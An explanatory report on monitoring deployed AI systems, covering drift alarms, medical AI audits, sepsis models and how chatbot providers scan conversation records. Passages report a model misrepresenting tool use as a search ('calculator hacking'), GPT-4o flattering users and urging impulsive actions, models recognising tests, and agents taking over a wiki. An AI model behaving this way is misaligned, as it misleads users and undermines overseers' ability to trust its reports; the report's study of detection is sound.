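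They then studied AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. They compared notes from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after an update to the scribe's model. The adaptive monitors again detected the change much faster than the fixed ones. This time, a monitor that used general numerical summaries of the text outperformed the question-based one, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. The researchers knew about this update, but they say vendors often make such changes without announcing them, a problem covered in the section on chatbots.

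### Detectable, but not necessarily harmful

After the scribe update, doctors less often had to restructure notes or delete irrelevant material, and many of the rheumatologists said the notes were better. An alarm would have correctly detected the change, even though patients did not need protection from it.

Rabanser and colleagues' method unexpectedly detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits. Researchers usually treat the two sets as random samples of the same data, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. This difference is real but has no practical effect on a model's accuracy.

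In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, and gave them to two models. A monitor that tracked the numbers inside each model just before its final answer raised an alarm in 97% of cases, while one that tracked the answers did so in 52%. They then changed the internal numbers in a way that, by construction, could not affect any of the model's 18 outputs. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests and the output monitor in none.

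The best monitor depends on the kind of harm, so a hospital has to decide which kind it cares about before choosing one. Badea and colleagues found that the average movement in the predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the accuracy of those probabilities would worsen. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other kinds of alteration. But the same signal did worse than that kind of guess at predicting how much the models' ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones would decline. A monitor of the models' internal numbers was better for this. The alterations were artificial and both models performed below the standard the researchers had set in advance, so the exact rankings may not carry over to hospitals. The result of the test with unchanged outputs is more robust, and it also held for two further models that did meet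 a quality standard.

The opposite failure is more dangerous. In the loan example, middle-income borrowers can start to default twice as often while every input and output looks the same. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version in which a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. A new microbe that is especially severe in children would make the model wrong about them, even if the mix of patients' ages stayed the same.

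Kore and colleagues still defend alarms about harmless shifts, because a shift can make the hospital's accuracy checks misleading. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month to match the usual mix of patients. They measure an error rate of 11%. If the mix reverses and staff keep checking the same number of men and women, they will still measure 11%, but the real rate will be 19%. That risk is a good reason to investigate an alarm, but not enough to justify switching the model off.

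### Tying the alarm to expected loss

A natural reply to these objections is to monitor the harm itself. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, define a loss for each decision, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The user sets a tolerance, meaning how much worse than normal the average loss may become. The alarm goes off when

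lower bound on the average loss so far > upper bound on the normal loss + tolerance

Both bounds allow for chance, so a change that leaves the loss within the tolerance should rarely set off an alarm, even if it is easy to see in the inputs.

Calculating a loss requires correct answers, which cost money to obtain. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine a few human-labelled cases with many labelled by another AI model. They use the human labels to work out the average error in the AI labels, then subtract it.

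The researchers tested the alarm on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 AI labels at each step. The questions became harder from step 200, and the average loss crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when they used only the human labels, so the AI labels shortened the detection delay from 250 steps to about 220. The researchers had accepted a false alarm risk of up to 25%, and a stricter limit on that risk would have lengthened the delay.

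The rule also averages the loss over the whole time since launch, so a long good record can delay detection of a recent failure. If the same sudden deterioration had started at step 2,000 instead of 200, the average would not have crossed the limit until around step 2,800. A bank would do better to restart the average at regular intervals or add a rule that uses only recent cases.

Prinster and colleagues designed WATCH to detect drift quickly with fewer needless alarms. It measures how unusual each prediction error is relative to earlier ones. When the mix of inputs changes, it gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift, while alarms from both mean the inputs have changed too much for the reweighting to correct.

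One test of WATCH used American data on medical spending and changed the mix of people in a way that did not hurt the predictions. An ordinary betting monitor raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. The paper also compares how many cases WATCH and an existing method that tracks a loss directly need to detect harmful concept drift.

| Data | WATCH, 1% risk of ever giving a false alarm | Loss tracking, same limit | WATCH, false alarms at least 20,000 cases apart on average | Loss tracking, same limit |
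|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter limit, WATCH was three to five times faster. Under the looser one, it was slightly faster on the first data set, no faster on the second and clearly faster only on the third. Much of the apparent delay from tracking losses therefore depends on which guarantee about false alarms the user wants.

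WATCH also needs the true outcome of each case, as does any method that ties alarms to actual losses. A bank that learns about defaults a year after making a loan cannot get such an alarm much sooner. Until then, its only automatic warning comes from detectors that monitor inputs and outputs. Their alarms don't prove that the model has failed, but the bank can reasonably use them to decide which loans to examine early.

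## Measuring accuracy when outcomes are late, missing or changed by the system

To measure accuracy in use, a bank or hospital compares a system's predictions with what later happened. But the outcome may not be known for months, staff may check it for only some cases, and the system's own advice may change the outcome.

### Late outcomes

Suppose the bank with the loan model looks in June at the loans it has made since January and finds that 2% are in default, compared with 9.5% when it built the model. The model has not necessarily improved, because most of these borrowers have had little time to default. A fair comparison uses loans of the same age, such as the share in default after 12 months, but then the newest figure is always for loans approved a year ago. Missed payments in the first three months give an earlier indication if the bank knows from past loans how often they lead to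 default, though that relationship can also change over time.

In medicine, false alarms and missed cases often come to light at different speeds. If software wrongly flags a chest X-ray, a CT scan may show the mistake within weeks, but a missed cancer may take a year to appear. If an update makes the software flag fewer people, a hospital will at first see fewer false alarms and hardly any extra misses, so accuracy will seem to have improved.

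### Cases that nobody checks

Some outcomes are never observed. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. A tuberculosis programme that sends only flagged people for laboratory testing can count its false alarms but not its missed cases.

A programme can estimate how many cases the software missed with a random audit of the people it cleared. Suppose the software reads 10,000 X-rays and flags 2,000 people, of whom 200 have tuberculosis. The programme then tests 400 of the 8,000 cleared people, chosen at random, and finds two more cases. Each cleared person had a one in 20 chance of selection, so each case found represents 20, and the estimated number of missed cases is 40. The software therefore caught about 200 of 240 cases, or 83%. Without the weighting, the programme would have counted 200 of 202 and reported 99%.

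With only two cases, the true number missed could be from about 5 to 145, which puts the detection rate between 58% and 98%. The programme can narrow this range by testing more of the people who scored just below the cut-off, where most missed cases probably are. It has to give everyone some chance of selection and record each person's chance.

The weights are less trustworthy when doctors decide whom to test, because the hospital then has to estimate each patient's chance of being tested from the records. If doctors tested some patients because they looked ill but didn't record that reason, the weights will be wrong.

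### How large an audit must be

The fewer cases an audit checks, the larger a fall in accuracy must be for the audit to detect it reliably. The table shows the smallest fall that an audit would detect four times out of five, assuming that the system used to be right in 90% of cases and that the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Cases checked | Smallest detectable fall | Time needed at 50 cases a week |
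|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 percentage points | 2 weeks |
| 400 | 3.9 points | 8 weeks |
| 1,000 | 2.4 points | 20 weeks |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | Almost 4 years |

Rare conditions need far larger audits. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered four American health systems, where about 3.3% of hospital visits involved sepsis. To notice a fall in the detection rate from 85% to 80%, a hospital would need about 340 patients with sepsis, which would require a random sample of about 10,500 patients. At ten minutes per record, one doctor would need about a year to review them.

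### A few expert labels and many automatic ones

Hospitals can measure accuracy with less expert time by adding labels from another AI model, as Zhang and colleagues did in their drift alarm. Suppose a language model checks 10,000 AI-written radiology reports and flags errors in 9% of them. Radiologists check a random 400 of these reports and find errors in 40. The language model had flagged 32 of the same 400, because it missed 12 reports with errors and wrongly flagged four. It understated the error rate in this sample by 8 in 400, or two percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 reports is 11%.

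The margin of error is about 2.0 points either way, compared with 2.9 from the radiologists' labels alone. To get the same margin without the language model, the radiologists would have to check about twice as many reports. If the automatic labels disagreed with the radiologists' labels on 40 of the 400 reports instead of 16, using them would not reduce the margin of error. The radiologists also have to keep checking reports, because an update to either AI system can change how often the automatic labels are wrong.

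The FDA is paying Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a panel of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, according to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026). The project includes a test on 1 million examinations.

### When the system changes the outcome

Hospitals use sepsis alerts to prevent the sepsis that the alerts predict. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, a model flags 100 who would all develop sepsis without early treatment, and misses 25 others who would too. Doctors treat the 100 and prevent 60 cases.

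| Measure | If alerts led to no treatment | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: flagged patients who develop sepsis | 100 of 100 (100%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Sensitivity: sepsis cases that the model flagged | 100 of 125 (80%) | 40 of 65 (62%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay free of sepsis | 875 of 900 (97%) | 875 of 900 (97%) |

The model has not changed, but its measured precision has fallen from 100% to 40%. A much worse model could produce the same figure. If only 50 of the 100 flagged patients were heading for sepsis and treatment prevented it in 10 of them, the hospital would also measure 40%.

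*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that a model appears worse the more cases its alerts prevent. In the paper's simulations, when alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured precision was about 65% below its true value.

Advice can also make a prediction come true. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives the example of a bank that charges borrowers more interest when a model rates them as risky, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's records then make the model look more accurate than it is.

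### How retraining can spoil a good model

Suppose the hospital retrains its sepsis model on these records without accounting for treatment. The new version estimates a 40% risk for patients like the 100 the old version flagged. If the alert threshold is 50%, it no longer flags such patients, doctors no longer treat them early, and the next 100 all develop sepsis. Retraining on those cases would bring the alerts back and start the cycle again.

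Retraining reinforces a model's mistakes when its predictions are self-fulfilling. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die regardless of treatment, doctors may offer palliative care instead of a cure. The patient's death then enters the training data as a correct prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl cite earlier research in which relying too heavily on a model's predictions raised its false positive rate after it trained on the results.

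### Withholding alerts at random

The most direct way to measure true accuracy is to withhold some alerts at random and see what happens to those patients. If the hospital withholds 10 of the 100 alerts and all 10 patients develop sepsis, the measured precision is 100%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 100%. But six of those patients would have avoided sepsis if their doctors had seen the alert.

Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically doubtful once doctors rely on a system and its use becomes standard care. It is easier to justify before launch, when the system can run silently, or when nobody knows whether its alerts help. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test two sepsis models silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

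Random assignment can also show whether predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl assign positive and negative predictions at random before anyone trains a model, then compare the results. If the outcome occurs at rates a and b in the two groups, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

cases for a significant difference. Rates of 10% and 5% require about 213 cases per group, while 10% and 9% require about 6,600. Even then, chance would hide the difference about half the time, so a real study would need more.

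### Recording treatment and adjusting for it

If a hospital can't withhold alerts, it needs a record of who got which treatment and when. Ansari and colleagues warn that simply adding treatment to the model as another input can make matters worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients most, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

Another option is to monitor only untreated patients, but these are mostly people whom the model considered low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this can still work if the hospital compares patients with similar characteristics. Either treatment must also be unrelated to patients' underlying risk within those groups, or doctors must keep selecting patients for treatment in the same way over time. As doctors trust the model more, they leave fewer flagged patients untreated, so a decline in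 its accuracy can go unnoticed for longer.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back:

effect of alerts = (effect of treatment × share treated after launch) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

true precision = measured precision − effect of alerts ÷ share flagged

Suppose doctors gave early treatment to 20 of every 1,000 patients before the hospital introduced the model and to 120 afterwards, and that this treatment lowers the risk by 60 percentage points in those who get it. The effect of the alerts is (−0.60 × 0.12) − (−0.60 × 0.02) = −0.06, or 60 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. True precision is 0.40 + 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 100%.

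The result is accurate only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is accurate. If the hospital mistakenly believed that treatment lowered the risk by 40 percentage points, it would calculate a precision of 80% and might start looking for a fault that doesn't exist. Estimating the effect from ordinary records requires data on everything that influences both treatment and outcome, and no test can confirm that every such factor has been recorded. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and it covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital stay. In simulations, its estimates were close to the true figures, but simulations can't show whether a hospital's records contain the data the method needs.

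### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an independent 2021 evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Doctors had not recognised how poorly the model performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

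Successful treatment could in principle explain part of the low detection rate, but a true rate of even 60% is implausible because doctors acting on the alerts would have had to prevent two-thirds of the cases the model flagged. Results of later evaluations varied widely between hospitals, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* calculates a combined AUROC of 0.65.

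Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues evaluated both on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 on a 100-point scale and another needed 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those cut-offs did not have sepsis.

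These results may overstate the new version's performance. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Wong and colleagues are reassured that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. But the steady rate is weak evidence that alerts didn't affect the labels, because they could have prevented some cases while adding the sepsis label to others. The comparison between versions has a similar weakness, since only the new one was sending alerts during the study.

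### How many hospitals monitor their AI

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% didn't know. These figures probably overstate regular monitoring, because a hospital that ran a single check after launch could answer yes. About half of the hospitals invited took part.

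The survey gives no costs, but hospitals' finances seem to affect whether they evaluate models on their own patients. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025), Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to do so. They suggest that other hospitals may skip this because of cost, a lack of technical skills or a belief that nobody requires it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops also named cost and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff as barriers.

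### The FDA's request for comment

In 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, and took comments until 1 December. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency acknowledged in its paper that makers mostly test devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not reliably predict how the devices will behave in hospitals.

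So far, more consultation and research contracts have followed, but no new requirements. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on generative AI devices, including how to monitor them, in a discussion paper that drew more than 500 comments. The agency also put AI on its list of guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

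The most practical step is a contract to monitor AI devices in real use, which the patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced in December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive had said in November that it was looking for hospitals to help design the method, but gave no price or timetable. According to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. It is unclear whether the contract resulted from the 2025 request.

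ECRI will need to collect data on treatment as well as predictions and outcomes. If its dashboards show unadjusted precision, a sepsis model will look worst in the hospitals where doctors act on its alerts most effectively.

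## Monitoring chatbots and agents through their records of use

The provider of a general-purpose chatbot monitors conversations because it rarely finds out what a user did with an answer, whereas a hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient had sepsis.

### What a provider records and checks

For each request, the provider can log the user's message, the model's answer, the model version and the server that ran it. An agent carries out tasks by running programs or using websites, so the provider also needs to log every action and its result. Otherwise a reviewer has only the agent's own account of what it did.

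Providers combine several checks on these records. Classifiers, which are AI models trained to detect particular kinds of content, can scan every conversation for known harms. Staff can read only a tiny share, mostly random samples and conversations that a classifier has flagged. Users can report failures that no classifier is built to detect, but someone who enjoys flattery or wanted help with a crime has no reason to complain. Providers also run a fixed set of test questions repeatedly. Because the questions stay the same, a lower score suggests a change in the model or the servers, and providers can use a sequential rule such as CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm.

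Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-checked monitoring among the field's open questions. Even a provider that uses all these checks may not be the first to notice a failure, as happened when OpenAI's agents took over the German-language wiki.

### Ten million conversations, 100 of them harmful

Suppose a provider has 10 million conversations, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need more than eight weeks to read all the flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate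 test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The provider can have a slower, more capable model review the flagged conversations before any person sees them. Suppose this model keeps 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the classifier | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
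| After the second model | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Staff now have 181 conversations to read, which takes six hours, but the provider misses nine more harmful ones. It can catch some of them by lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging a conversation. If the classifier then catches 98% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, the second model sends staff 88 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones. Staff need about 20 hours to read these, and they find seven more harmful conversations than they did with the higher threshold.

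These figures hold only if the second model doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. If it makes the same kinds of mistakes and keeps 20% of the harmless conversations in the table, staff get 2,000 false alarms instead of 100.

### Estimating the harms that were missed

In practice, the provider doesn't know that its classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations helps little, because the 10 missed cases make up only about one in a million of them. Staff who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would almost certainly find no missed cases, and finding none would be compatible with as many as 3,000.

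The provider gets a better estimate if it samples most heavily just below the classifier's cut-off and weights the results, as in the tuberculosis audit. It can also use a second source of cases, such as user reports. If users report 20 harmful conversations and the classifier had already flagged 18 of them, this suggests that it detects 90% of cases and missed about 10 in addition to the 90 it caught. But with only 20 reports, the number missed could be anywhere from one to about 40. The estimate of missed cases will also be too low if users mostly report blatant cases, which are the easiest for a classifier to catch.

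*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes another check at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A language model scored how concerning each conversation in a random sample was. The team compared these scores with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers, one group of similar conversations at a time. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers often flagged CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats the language model's score as the truth, so it can't reveal a harm that both the model and the classifiers missed.

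### Summaries that hide individuals

Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, is the system that forms these groups. Analysts can use it to study conversations without reading them:

1. A model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts.
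4. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group.
5. A last model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and it identified the right category 94% of the time. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

The method loses rare events because the 100 harmful conversations in the example might end up in 100 different groups, or form one that is too small to keep. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Used this way, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

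Mistakes in the summaries are also hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used Clio to study about 250,000 conversations. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to check. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will do so even when nothing went wrong. Using the result to measure harm would therefore give far too high a figure. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had distorted them.

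Clio's privacy protection depends largely on language models following instructions, and how well it works is disputed. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the pilot's summaries and could not. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, instead added their own conversations to the data in a local copy of Clio. Knowing only an invented patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical because it publishes a study's sampling period only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could have the details in advance. The two results are compatible because the Imperial team looked only at what an outsider could learn from finished summaries.

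*Urania* (2025) describes an alternative with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's conversations can change the published summary. The guarantee holds regardless of how the language model behaves. But it requires deliberate randomness, which obscures small groups and makes such a system even less suited to finding rare harms.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

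In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout began, and it finished the next day.
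- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching early use and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage.
- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't name sycophancy. However, the results on OpenAI's test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and later called that the wrong decision. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

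Users' approval was a poor safeguard here because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it believes probably made the problem worse. Users in the trial then rewarded the same quality that the training had. The testers' unease deserved more weight because it didn't depend on whether the model had pleased them.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only a tester's impression.

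### Three faults in Claude

User reports also drew attention to problems with Claude in 2025, but this took weeks rather than days. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problems to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault sends about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers |
| 25–26 August | Two more faults appear: one puts stray characters into answers, such as Thai script in English text, and the other can discard the most likely next word |
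| 29 August | A routine change to how servers share work sends more requests to the wrong servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2–16 September | Anthropic reverses two of the faults and finishes fixing the routing on its own platforms |
| 17 September | Anthropic closes the incident in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025) |

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

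Anthropic's own tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Even without these recoveries, the routing fault would have been hard to detect. If every misrouted request had failed, a test score of 90% would have fallen by only 0.7 percentage points, and reliably detecting so small a fall takes more than 10,000 questions. At the fault's peak, the score could have fallen by 14 points, which 100 questions would probably reveal, but only if they passed through the same routing as customers' requests. In response, Anthropic planned to run tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

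Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the answers people were complaining about.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users came from a planned measurement, not a response to a particular alarm. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to define several kinds of worrying conversation and estimate how common they were. It published the shares below in October 2025. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure that Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

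| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding their totals would count some people more than once. The estimate of 560,000 covers anyone whose messages show the signs, whatever they were asking for, though Windows Central describes the group as people turning to ChatGPT for mental health help.

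Such low rates are very sensitive to false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000 would report 0.01% even if no user had psychosis or mania. OpenAI gives no error rates for its detectors and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The figures are therefore a rough guide to scale, and a small change in a later estimate would be weak evidence of a real change among users.

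OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory responses in such conversations by 65% to 80%. What counts as unsatisfactory is partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians judging whether responses were acceptable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Random yes-or-no judgments would agree 50% of the time. Conversation records also cannot show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, made it worse or helped.

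### Testing from outside whether a model has changed

Many companies build products on a model that another firm runs and provides over the internet. As with AI scribes, the supplier may update the model without notice, but outsiders can test for such updates cheaply.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some hosts return the highest probabilities along with the answer. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. Because the probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, the team compared the average over 24 requests with the average over the previous 24 and flagged only very large jumps. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, this would cost $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older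 methods.

The team found 37 suspected changes, or roughly one per model every 14 months. It asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes, but two did not answer and two said they could not share details. Without confirmation, the team can't tell how many of the 37 were real. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether answers got worse.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a hosted model using only the text it returns. This is useful because only 23% of the hosted models the researchers could reach also returned token probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. The model then returns sometimes one and sometimes the other, even when set to choose the most likely token. A tiny change to the model breaks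 the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The researchers tracked 53 hosted models for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which on 29 January 2026 had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

A host could cheat by recognising such test prompts and sending them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by avoiding recognisable patterns of queries. The auditor compares the hosted model's answers with those of an authentic copy on their own computer, so the method works only for models that anyone can download.

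None of these tests is well suited to intermittent faults. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

Providers can also use old conversations to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes details that identify users and cuts each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next answer. Another model then checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, OpenAI counts misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations to see how accurate the prediction was.

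*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least that factor, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

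For one model, GPT-5.4, simply assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate as replay across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose frequency changed substantially. Such changes matter most when deciding on a release, but nobody knows beforehand which kinds will change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. A provider that had stopped checking at release would therefore have underestimated the problem by a factor of about 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, including differences in the tools a model can use.

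Agents are harder to replay because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the files involved may have changed since. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using 120,000 records of its employees' coding agents. When that model had access to the original files and records, an automated judge could barely distinguish simulated runs from real ones.

Replay reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of conventional evaluations. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. The 100 harmful conversations in the earlier example, a rate of one in 100,000, would be close to that limit. Some checks also depend on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and they will fail if future models reveal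 less of it.

Outside auditors can replay WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Predictions based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's own recent data.

### Conversations that no provider sees

The records that providers study leave out much of the business use of AI. OpenAI's main replay study excluded business accounts, software that connects directly to its models, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. Anthropic's published studies with Clio also leave out business customers. The company does run Clio on some of their traffic for safety investigations, but exempts certain trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. These exclusions protect trade secrets and patients' records, but the rate of misbehaviour in consumer chats may be a poor guide to how often an agent that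 handles payments for a bank misbehaves.

The provider of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gets no records of use unless it also hosts the model. It also cannot withdraw a faulty version, because copies remain on other people's computers. Monitoring falls to whoever runs the model. The AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months will cover only high-risk systems, so a company that runs an ordinary chatbot on an open-weight model may keep none. Nobody could then search past conversations after an incident.

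## Searching past records after an incident

In a look-back search, a provider that has had an incident checks its stored records for earlier cases of the same kind. The first case anyone notices is often not the first to occur, as with the Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses.

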